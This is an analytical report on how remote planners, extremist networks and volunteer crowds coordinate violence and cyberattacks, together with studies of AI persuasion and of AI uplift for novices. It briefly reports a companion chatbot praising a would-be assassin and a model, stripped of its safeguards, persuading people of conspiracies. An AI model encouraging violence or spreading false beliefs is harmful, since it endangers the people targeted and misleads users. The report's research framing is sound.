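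The planners seldom had to convert anyone. Abdulkader contacted Hussain first, and Emanuel Lutchman, in New York State, found a planner's contact details in an Islamic State document. Many sympathizers, however, would not act. Hussain and a colleague asked Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, a Minnesota man who had been debating Islamic State members online, to carry out an attack, and he refused.

Coaching took a lot of time. On the day of the Garland attack, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with someone overseas, reportedly Hussain. A dozen operatives could not have given hundreds of recruits that much attention, but a language model could. It is less clear that followers would want it from a model. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens think that much of the planners' authority came from living in Islamic State territory, and that they might lose credibility elsewhere. A model would have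 to pass as a fighter in Raqqa, or followers would have to accept a machine's approval.

The planners' instructions were similar enough that Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens suspected a common script. Different planners told recruits to carry a weapon in case of arrest and to record a pledge of allegiance before attacking. Such repetition helps investigators connect recruits who have never met.

### How remotely guided plots fared

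None of the eight American plots that Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens identified killed its intended victims. Only the one in Garland reached its target, and police killed both gunmen before they could enter the building. In at least five of the plots, an FBI informant or undercover agent was in contact with one of the plotters. Lutchman's three accomplices all worked for the FBI. His planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, also arranged for $700 to reach Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, a former soldier in Virginia, and put Jalloh in touch with an FBI informant. Al-Sudani knew his American recruits only through messages and believed the informant was a fellow supporter.

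Some guided attackers in Europe did kill people. Islamic State contacts used an encrypted app to direct a man who drove a truck into a crowd in Stockholm in April 2017, killing five people. In France, investigators linked the planner Rachid Kassim to at least two plots that had at first looked like the work of people acting alone. He may also have been behind more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016. His is about the closest case here to one coordinator directing many amateurs, and most of his known recruits failed.

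The deadliest attacks depended on training. By Nesser's count, jihadists killed at least 345 people in Europe from 2014 to 2018. Trained fighters from the same Islamic State network killed 162 of them, in Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016. Another 86 died in Nice, where investigators found no evidence that the group had directed the driver. That leaves fewer than 100 deaths from all the other attacks, whether or not they were guided remotely.

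Closer guidance may even have lowered the chance of success. Olde (2018), in a master's thesis at Leiden University, found that plotters in closer contact with the Islamic State preferred more complex attacks and succeeded less often. Complex plans have more ways to fail, and each message gives police another chance to notice the plot. But the comparison is biased. Police who intercept a planner's messages find recruits who might never have acted, while inspired people who quietly give up never enter a dataset. Investigators who cannot read an attacker's encrypted messages may also wrongly record a guided attack as an inspired one.

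The plotters in a 2017 Sydney case received unusually close direction and got much further than most. *Operation Silves*, an account that draws on the trials, describes how two brothers, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, tried to bomb an airliner with 400 passengers. They took instructions from another brother in Syria and from an engineer there, Basil Hassan, whose real name they apparently never learned. Because of the family tie, Hassan knew that the recruits were genuine, which the planners in the American cases could not know. He also supplied a partly built bomb, which spared the brothers the hardest technical work, and used photographs to check and correct their progress. The plot ran for six months before a foreign intelligence service alerted Australia.

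Even so, Hassan's control was limited. He could correct a technical mistake in a photograph, but he could not see that Khaled had lost his nerve. Khaled abandoned one task because it seemed too difficult and dangerous. On the day of the flight, he put the bomb in the luggage of a third brother, who knew nothing about it, but took it back out when an airline employee objected to the amount of luggage. He then lied to Hassan about this, and the judge attributed both decisions to self-preservation.

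An AI model in Hassan's place might have given clearer technical help and answered at any hour, but like Hassan, it would have depended on Khaled's honesty.

### Terrorgram: status in place of pay

Terrorgram, a white supremacist community on Telegram, had much less formal organization than the Islamic State, which had territory, a hierarchy and staff. Its followers believed in accelerationism, the idea that violence and sabotage can hasten the collapse of society and clear the way for a white state. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reports in its profile *Terrorgram Collective* that Terrorgram's propaganda calls earlier far-right killers "saints" and urges readers to copy them.

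This reward costs the movement almost no money. A paid recruit may complain about a late payment or tell the police, but a follower who wants to become a saint expects the reward only after the attack. Followers also learn from earlier killers what kinds of target and what sort of manifesto will win approval, so a coordinator has less to explain.

A Slovak member of the community named Beňadik ran at least five neo-Nazi channels and two chat groups, one of which eventually had nearly 5,000 subscribers. Longreads' *How a Global Online Network of White Supremacists Groomed a Teen* (2025), which introduces an investigation by ProPublica and the television program FRONTLINE, says he presented himself as a wise leader and offered tips. A Slovak teenager in the community later shot three people at an LGBT bar in Bratislava, killing two. ProPublica's *Inside Terrorgram* calls the shooting, which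 at first looked like a lone attack, the culmination of a coordinated, international recruiting effort.

The American case was against the group's leaders, who called themselves the Terrorgram Collective. The Department of Justice's *Leaders of Transnational Terrorist Group Charged with Soliciting Hate Crimes* announced 15 counts against Dallas Humber, of California, and Matthew Allison, of Idaho, including soliciting the murder of federal officials and conspiring to support terrorists. Humber pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to 30 years in prison in December 2025. Allison had not been convicted when the Los Angeles Times' *California woman led transnational ‘Terrorgram’ group from her home in the suburbs* (2025) reported her sentence.

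The Department of Justice's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* attributes violence in several countries to people whom Humber and the group "inspired and guided". Besides the Bratislava shooting, it lists an attack on two schools in Aracruz, Brazil, that killed four people, and the stabbing of five people outside a mosque in Eskişehir, Turkey. It also lists plots against energy facilities in New Jersey and Tennessee. ProPublica and FRONTLINE linked 35 crimes to the wider community. Since "inspired and guided" covers everything from reading a channel to getting personal advice, these totals don't show how many attackers were recruits and how many were only readers.

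The users' language made the difference harder to see. Briefly's *Alleged white supremacist terrorist pleads guilty to targeting man* reports that, according to another member's plea agreement, users often wrote "(REDACTS)" instead of "murder" to give themselves some deniability. A filter that looks for explicit threats could easily miss such messages, but someone who knew the group would find the habit a useful clue.

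Arrests and sanctions hurt Terrorgram. Milo Comerford of ISD, an institute that studies extremism, said many chats closed voluntarily after the United States and Australia imposed sanctions, because members feared prosecution. ProPublica and FRONTLINE reported that experts expected the users to find another platform.

### Coercion in 764 and the Com

Members of 764, a network that grew out of groups a Texas teenager started in 2021, use coercion. The network belongs to the Com (short for "community"), a loose collection of mostly young people involved in hacking, extortion and violence. The Washington Examiner's *‘Definition of evil’* reports that, according to the Justice Department, members of 764 and a related group befriended children and manipulated them into harming themselves, performing sexual acts or torturing animals on camera. An abuser can use one humiliating recording to demand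 another.

Members compete for status with what they obtain from victims. Alexis Chavez, who led a splinter group, coerced several girls to gain notoriety within the wider network, according to CyberScoop's *764 splinter group leader sentenced to 40 years in jail*. Members therefore have a reason to find new victims even if no leader tells them to.

The FBI said in May 2025 that it was investigating more than 250 people linked to 764, with cases in all 55 of its field offices. In August 2026 a court sentenced Kyle Spitze, a 27-year-old who had helped lead the network, to 77 years in prison, a record according to CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026).

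Most of this abuse has no goal beyond the abuse itself, so 764 is an imperfect example of a campaign. But it shows that strangers can make people act against their own interests through messages alone, without money or a shared cause. Coerced children also differ from committed followers because they may want to be rescued, which gives them more reason to talk. The coercion fails if a victim tells someone and gets help.

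### Stochastic terrorism

Some writers say networks such as Terrorgram practise stochastic terrorism. The term comes from risk modelling and refers to public speech that makes it likely that someone in a large audience will commit violence, although nobody can predict who or when. The arithmetic is the same as for a crowd of recruits. If a channel has 5,000 subscribers and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking within a year, the chance of at least one attack is 39%, even if the channel's owner doesn't know who any of the subscribers are.

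The concept fits Terrorgram in that its leaders wanted attacks and addressed an audience in which a few people were willing to carry them out. The objection is that it blurs incitement with coordination. Nobody knows how likely any audience is to produce an attacker, and after an attack it is easy to find hostile speech that the attacker had heard. The same label can then cover both a politician who insults a minority and an organizer who asks a particular teenager to kill someone.

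American law treats these two cases differently. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Asking someone to commit a specific crime is solicitation, a separate offence. Prosecutors charged Humber with solicitation and conspiracy, so they did not have to prove that her propaganda had raised the general level of violence.

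The distinction also affects detection. Coaching and direction involve conversations that an informant can join or a platform can sometimes find. An inspired attacker may leave only a record of having read something that thousands of others also read.

### Whether AI persuasion leads to violence

Extremists already use AI for propaganda. ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes younger jihadist supporters who have embraced AI-generated content. It is evidence of their enthusiasm but doesn't measure whether the content persuades anyone.

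Controlled experiments have measured AI persuasion, mostly on ordinary political questions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the comparisons where the two differed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people across 707 political issues and found that personalization added little. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting raised it by up to 27%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

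If the larger study is right, a recruiter wouldn't need a file on each target. A model that produces many plausible claims, true or not, would help more.

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist belief. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. With its safeguards removed, the model increased belief in the theory when told to argue for it about as effectively as it reduced belief when told to argue against it.

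In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions or give money to charity. Petition signing rose by about 20 percentage points, but the researchers found no correlation between a model's effect on people's opinions and its effect on their behavior. A model that is good at changing minds is therefore not necessarily good at getting people to act, even when the action takes a few seconds and carries no risk.

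Nobody has shown that either effect carries over to recruiting people for violence. No ethical experiment could test this directly, and an ordinary survey experiment would be too small to detect or rule out an effect that would matter a great deal across millions of users. Suppose a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who would commit an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. That would mean less than one additional attacker among 77,000 participants, but a hundred among ten million users.

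They also concentrate on a step that the Islamic State's planners could often skip. Abdulkader and Lutchman already supported the group when they found their planners, who gave them approval, a target and a reason to attack at home. An experiment closer to that situation would test whether a model can keep committed people on a difficult and unpleasant task for weeks.

Court records contain a few cases of chatbots in something like this role. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021 to kill the Queen, had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. But Chail was mentally ill and had tried to get a job near the royal family before he used the app, so the chatbot encouraged a plan he already had. Federal investigators said the man who bombed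 a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had used an AI chat program for technical research. They also accused a man he had met online, who shared his beliefs, of supplying materials. Investigators in neither case described a coordinator who had set up the chatbot or sent the attacker to it.

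## Crowdsourced cyberattacks by volunteers

In a crowdsourced cyberattack, a programmer writes an attack tool, a coordinator publishes a list of targets, and volunteers run the tool at home. Only the programmer needs technical skill. Each volunteer contributes a device and an internet address that defenders have not yet blocked. Joining takes a few minutes, and volunteers risk much less than people who attack for a movement, who risk prison or death.

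Most of these campaigns use distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a website with traffic until real visitors cannot reach it. The site usually recovers once the traffic stops or the owner filters it out.

| | Operation Payback | IT Army of Ukraine | NoName057(16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | September 2010 | February 2022 | March 2022 |
| Size | Thousands of volunteers at its peak | About 300,000 channel subscribers at its peak, number of attackers unknown | About 4,000 volunteers |
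| Incentive | Anger at companies, fun | Defending Ukraine | Pro-Russian views, small payments, ranks |
| Effect | Hours of downtime for company websites | Mostly temporary outages | Mostly temporary outages |
| Fate | Faded after a few months, followed by arrests | Kept going with a smaller following | Resumed within days of a police operation |

### Operation Payback

Anonymous, a loose movement of internet users, started Operation Payback against organizations that fought online piracy. In December 2010, the movement attacked PayPal, Visa and MasterCard, which had stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents. Volunteers used a free program called the Low Orbit Ion Cannon. In one mode, organizers in a chat room could aim every connected copy at the same target, so volunteers only had to leave the program running.

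The attackers knocked Visa's and MasterCard's public websites offline for hours, although card payments largely continued. PayPal later put its costs at £3.5 million. The volunteers may have caused little of this damage. Parmy Olson's *We Are Anonymous* (2012), a history of the movement, attributes most of the attack traffic against PayPal to a couple of people with botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

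The program did not hide the volunteers' internet addresses, but most volunteers faced no charges. In July 2011, American prosecutors charged 14 people over the PayPal attack, and in 2013 a British court jailed one organizer, Christopher Weatherhead, for 18 months.

### The IT Army of Ukraine

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, called for a volunteer "IT Army". Within about a week its Telegram channel had 290,000 followers, according to Fortune's *Ukraine digital army brews cyberattacks intel and infowar* (2022). Organizers posted new Russian targets most mornings. Euromaidan Press (2024) describes a ready-made kit that came with installation guides and let volunteers schedule when their computers would take part.

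*Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) measured how much volunteers actually did. The researchers, most of them at Cambridge, collected data from January to June 2022. The data covered 358,000 reported website defacements, in which hackers replace a page with their own message, and 1.7 million recorded DDoS attacks. It also included 441 announcements and about 58,000 replies from the IT Army's channel. The researchers interviewed two people from teams that had defaced Russian or Ukrainian sites.

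On the day of the invasion, Russia's share of the world's recorded defacements jumped from 0.6% to 14.5%. One person carried out 178 of that day's 209 attacks on Russian sites, so the jump was not the mass response it appeared to be. Defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites returned to normal after about two weeks. The DDoS wave started later and lasted about a month. One interviewee said, "I join fast and leave fast."

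Interest in the IT Army's channel faded in the same way. Its first set of attack instructions, in March, had 240,000 views but drew replies from only 197 users. By May and June, new instructions got roughly a quarter as much engagement. The organizers also seemed to run short of ideas, and on some days told volunteers to continue with the previous day's targets.

Vu and colleagues then compared the channel's 3,845 targets with the attacks they had recorded. Defacers hit only 59 of the targets, and never on the day the channel named them. The overlap with DDoS attacks was much larger, at 707 of 2,291 internet addresses (31%), though people outside the IT Army could have carried out some of those attacks.

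Other accounts credit the IT Army with more. CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine* says that in October 2022 its members reportedly broke into the systems of an electricity company near St Petersburg and caused outages across the region. Kirichenko (2024), in *Ukraine's IT hacker army requires a non-technical solution to scale*, called the group "more effective than ever" after a June 2024 attack disrupted Russian banks. The group described that attack as the largest DDoS attack in history. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Russian researchers, who have little reason to flatter the group, also judged that it had "maintained its momentum". The researchers said regional internet companies, many poorly protected, were among the worst hit.

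Part of the disagreement comes from limits in the Cambridge data. The sensors recorded only DDoS attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers, so they missed traffic sent directly from volunteers' computers. The data also end in June 2022, long before the bank attack. Breaking into an electricity company is a different task from flooding a website. If the report is right, a few skilled people probably broke in, and their success is little evidence of what the other subscribers could do.

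According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the channel lost many of its subscribers, but a committed network kept attacking and caused only temporary damage. Most of the evidence here fits that description. A coordinator can therefore expect a huge crowd in the first week and a much smaller group afterwards. That may be enough for a single attack on a chosen date, but a long campaign needs some way to keep people involved.

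### Paying volunteers: NoName057(16)

NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that appeared in March 2022, uses money and games to recruit volunteers for cyberattacks. The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the news outlet Vot Tak into DDoSia, the group's volunteer project. Recruits sign up through a Telegram bot, install a program and press "Start". Administrators choose the targets, and the program carries out the attacks. Adverts promised that people could "learn hacking in 15 minutes" and did not mention that DDoS attacks are a crime, including in Russia.

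The program counts each volunteer's successful requests to the target and converts them into a private currency. Half a million requests in a day earn 100 rubles, or about $1.20. If all 4,000 volunteers earned that much, the group would pay out less than $5,000 a day. Volunteers can earn more by adding devices or recruiting friends, and they rise through military-style ranks to "General Dosi". The group also published a daily leaderboard, according to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups* (2025).

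Automatic counting helps the group avoid disputes over proof like those that followed the London arsons, although a researcher told Dark Reading, a cybersecurity site, that volunteers could "easily" fake their statistics.

The volunteers were not very effective at first. In *Beware of DDosia, a botnet created to facilitate DDoS attacks*, Avast counted roughly 1,400 attempted attacks between August and November 2022, and 190 of them (about 13%) succeeded. The group's earlier botnet of infected devices had succeeded about 40% of the time, according to Avast's *DDosia Project*. The group never relied on volunteers alone. Eurojust reports in *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025) that it also built a botnet from hundreds of servers. As with Operation Payback, it is hard to tell how much of the damage the volunteers did.

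The volunteers may be more useful to the group as publicity than as attackers. Before Denmark's municipal elections in November 2025, the group named Denmark as its next target and then took down government, police and party websites. Local authorities bought backup generators, printed voter lists and put camping lanterns in polling stations. Most of the sites came back quickly and the vote went ahead normally.

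American prosecutors say NoName057(16) was a state-sanctioned project, run partly by employees of a Russian government-created organization that monitors young people's internet use. Europol names two of that organization's managers as the main coordinators. Both managers deny this. The only defendant in the American case, a Ukrainian woman, has pleaded not guilty.

### Operation Eastwood and what followed

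In July 2025, police in Europe and the United States acted against the group in Operation Eastwood. They disrupted more than 100 servers, searched 24 homes and issued seven arrest warrants, but the main suspects were in Russia. They also used a messaging app to warn about 1,100 supporters that they could be prosecuted. The messages were an easy way to reach people who may have thought of DDoSia as a game, but nobody has published figures on how many stopped taking part.

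New control servers appeared on the day the operation ended, according to Clowser's presentation for the security company Recorded Future. The group has changed servers constantly since then. Censys' *Investigating the Infrastructure Behind DDoSia's Attacks* found about six active at any time, lasting an average of two and a half days.

Vot Tak and the research group RKS.Global recorded 56,231 attack commands in the eight months before Eastwood and 61,666 in the eight months after, an increase of 10%. The monthly averages they published, about 6,300 and 7,708, imply an increase of 22%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Either way, the coordinators kept giving orders, but the count does not measure how many volunteers still carried them out, which is the number the warnings were meant to reduce.

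The group's own claims are unreliable. In autumn 2026 it claimed to have hacked commercial freezers in Europe, but *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?* (Shakirov, 2026) found that it offered no evidence and made the claim only after someone else had suggested it was responsible. The EU sanctioned the group that November (The Brussels Times, *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group*, 2026). The sanctions make it illegal for Europeans to send the group money, but its volunteers mostly receive money from the group rather than give it.

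### How fast a crowd can form

The best measurements of fast recruitment come from a harmless contest. In December 2009 DARPA, the American military's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. An intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. A team from MIT found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) reports that the team had recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours beforehand.

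The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon and promised half of it to the finder. The finder's recruiter would get half as much, that person's recruiter half of that, and so on. If Ann joined through the team's website and recruited Ben, who recruited Carla, who found a balloon, Carla would get $2,000, Ben $1,000 and Ann $500, leaving $500 unspent. The payments for a balloon would total less than $4,000 however long the chain grew.

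In an ordinary treasure hunt, people have a reason to keep quiet, since every new searcher is a competitor. Here Ben could earn money from a balloon he had no chance of seeing, and Carla lost no money by being recruited by him, because the finder always gets $2,000.

Each participant still recruited only 0.8 others on average, and a chain eventually dies out when each person in it recruits fewer than one other. The team kept growing because 845 people started their own chains, which averaged about five people each, though the largest had 602. A coordinator who copied the scheme would therefore also need hundreds of people to sign up directly. MIT attracted them with a famous name, a legal task and a public contest. A coordinator planning a crime would have none of these without a very good cover story.

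The scheme also requires a record of who recruited whom, which would be very useful to investigators if they seized it. Another weakness is that the scheme rewards people for inventing recruits. If Carla pretended to recruit one fake person, who recruited a second, who then reported the balloon, she would collect $3,500 through her three identities, and Ben's share would fall to $250. Pickard and colleagues found no successful fraud of this kind, possibly because the contest was too short for anyone to think of it.

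*Homophily and the Speed of Social Mobilization* (2014) describes a later British contest that used the same halving rewards to get people to search for five "knights" in parks and on online maps. DDoSia's bonuses for bringing in friends are a similar incentive, though they pay for continuing work instead of a single discovery.

### Sabotage from inside

Anyone can join an open crowd, including people who want it to fail. The balloon hunters had to sort through many false sightings, some with doctored photographs. This was fairly easy because a real balloon tended to draw several independent reports from the same place.

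The crowd in DARPA's 2011 Shredder Challenge had no such protection. Contestants had to reassemble shredded documents, and a team at the University of California, San Diego, let volunteers move the pieces around on a shared online board. Saboteurs joined and scattered pieces that others had fitted together. *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving* (Stefanovitch et al., 2014) found that the crowd corrected honest mistakes well but could not recover from the deliberate attack, even though very few people carried it out. A small team of programmers using its own software won the contest.

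DDoS campaigns are more like the balloon hunt, where a false report wasted a little of the organizers' time, than the shared board, where one bad move undid other people's work. A volunteer who sends no traffic does not block traffic from the others. However, the campaigns are vulnerable to spies. RKS.Global studied DDoSia by downloading it, and the IT Army posted its targets on a public channel that Russian defenders could also read.

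### Harassment and extortion

Online harassment suits a crowd for similar reasons. Hundreds of insults from different people are harder to block than hundreds from one account, and no one needs training to send them.

Some campaigns also depend on a person with inside access. During the pandemic, strangers invaded online classes to shout abuse or show pornography, a practice called Zoombombing. In *A First Look at Zoombombing* (2021), Ling and colleagues examined more than 200 public calls for such attacks on Twitter and the forum 4chan. Most came from people with legitimate access to the meeting, often students in the class, who posted the link and password for others to use. A password offers little protection when an invited student shares it, and a school that looked only at the intruders would miss the person who organized them.

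Extortionists have tried to hire such crowds. In October 2025 The Register, a technology news site, reported that Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, a group linked to ShinyHunters, was offering people $10 in Bitcoin to harass executives at companies it was trying to extort. The group said it had already paid some of them, but there is little evidence beyond its claims that many people took part or that any company gave in in response. Still, the offer shows that a coordinator may not need to pay much when the task is only to send unpleasant emails.

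### Which tasks suit a crowd

Crowds do best at repetitive tasks whose results a coordinator can check easily. A program can count requests, and anyone can see whether a website is down. Having many volunteers is especially useful when the target tries to block or ignore each sender, because each volunteer brings a separate address or a real identity. Rented servers or a botnet can send as much traffic as thousands of home computers, and AI agents may replace volunteers in other online tasks, but real identities are harder to fake.

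Crowds do badly when the parts of a task depend on each other, when the plan must stay secret, or when the task changes as the target responds. Breaking into a protected system usually involves all three. The American indictments suggest how much these difficulties matter. They cover NoName057(16) and also Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which prosecutors say Russian military intelligence founded and directed. That group had more than 75,000 Telegram followers but at times only a little over 100 members, some of them minors. Prosecutors say it tampered with the controls of American water systems, spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons, and caused an ammonia leak at a meat plant in Los Angeles. By this account, a group far smaller than DDoSia did physical damage that DDoSia's volunteers never did by flooding websites.

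But these intrusions may not have required great expertise. American agencies said that such groups look for industrial equipment connected to the internet with minimal security. A volunteer who has only ever pressed "Start" may therefore need much less skill to do physical damage than a professional hacker has, and might manage it with good guidance.

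## What AI guidance adds to an unskilled person

A chatbot can help someone repairing a boiler for the first time by naming the broken part, putting the steps in order, translating the manual and suggesting what to try when the flame goes out. It can't supply the part, steady the person's hands or make them willing to work near gas. The beginner may also follow a wrong suggestion that an experienced fitter would reject immediately.

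AI guidance can supply the knowledge, planning, language and troubleshooting that a recruit lacks. It might not make up for a lack of hands-on skill, materials, nerve or the judgement to recognize bad advice. In the Sydney bomb plot, Khaled Khayat had an engineer to correct his work but still lost his nerve.

Researchers call the gain "uplift", meaning how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other resources they have. A novice who does well with a chatbot might have done just as well with a search engine, so good trials give the control group ordinary internet access. Most of these trials concern biology, because AI companies fear their models could help beginners make weapons.

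### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

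Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) finished the core sequence, against five of the 76 others (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. AI users tended to get further before they got stuck, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

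The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. But they did not treat laboratory skill as the only obstacle to an attack. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

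During the trial, participants who used AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

Twenty people working without AI, each with a 6.6% chance of success, would have about a 74% chance of at least one success. But Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory, supplies and hourly pay, and let them do the tasks separately rather than as one project. Few coordinators could provide these conditions for one novice, let alone twenty, and a chatbot would not provide them either.

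### Wrong advice, or clumsy hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the result was only partly due to laboratory work's dependence on tacit knowledge, the kind people get from practice and cannot easily learn from text. The team, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks.

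One task began with picking the right materials from a list, which needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having passed this step, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. That rate understates their hands-on skill, because many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%.

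The higher figure may overstate the participants' manual skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. The models often gave wrong advice on a problem they had enough information to solve, and beginners did not notice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what current models would add.

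### Novices at a computer

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models and others only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, not of these percentages.

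Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. The novices were also too confident. When those using AI said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the control group. Recruits who are wrong more than half the time when they feel certain are a serious problem for a coordinator who cannot check their work.

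On one of the eight test sets, the control group scored slightly higher than the group with AI (58% against 53%). Both groups had received the scientific paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search for information, though model refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the result. If they are right, a chatbot helps recruits less when they already have a good manual.

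Novice hackers also benefit, though less dramatically. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, which experts had divided into steps. Participants given code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 1.71, and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was not statistically significant. In that analysis, a random participant with AI code had an estimated 59% chance of beating a random one without it, where 50% would mean no effect.

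Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This matters for a coordinator who has to take whoever answers an advert. The help came as finished code, which one person could generate and pass on to everyone else, so the recruits might never use a model themselves.

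Beginners who do use a model may keep needing it. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 participants in which some consultants had access to ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their skills. They scored higher than the control group, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. A recruit who learns this little has to return to the chatbot with each new problem. That gives the provider more conversations to examine, and a ban could take away much of the recruit's ability.

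### Planning alone and in teams

Only one of these trials, published by RAND in 2024, tested teams. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it. Fifteen small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with only the internet and others with the internet and a model from summer 2023. Experts found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. Each team worked on its whole plan together, unlike recruits who each receive one fragment from a coordinator and may never meet. Nobody appears to have published a trial of that arrangement.

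Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, ran a larger planning study. For most topics they chose people with a little relevant education, such as a single college course, and asked them to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks for a fictional attacker. One group used AI from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third used a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

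Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement from AI only in the radiological plans. For the other plans, AI's instructions were sometimes rated as highly as a good expert teacher's would be, but the researchers did not confirm that the plans were materially better than those written with a search engine. A safety test that grades only the quality of a model's answers could therefore overstate what a novice can do with them.

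The most recent trial provides very little evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes 20 people who planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, and one extreme result distorted the averages. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a trial this small could easily miss an important effect.

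| Trial | Published | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | 15 teams | AI and internet vs. internet | No significant difference in plans |
| Hong and colleagues | February 2026 | 153 novices | AI and internet vs. internet | 5.2% vs. 6.6% finished the laboratory work |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2026 | 57 novices | AI and internet vs. internet | About 17% vs. 5% correct |
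| Che and colleagues | 2026 | 38 novices | AI-written code vs. internet | 0.88 of a step further |
| Gupta and colleagues | July 2026 | People with a little relevant education | AI vs. search engine | Material improvement in radiological plans only |
| Reflection | November 2026 | 20 novices | One AI model vs. another | No significant difference |

### Why knowledge tests and hands-on trials disagree

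In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher on the Active Site trial writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Participants in that trial could use o3, but it did not make them competent virologists.

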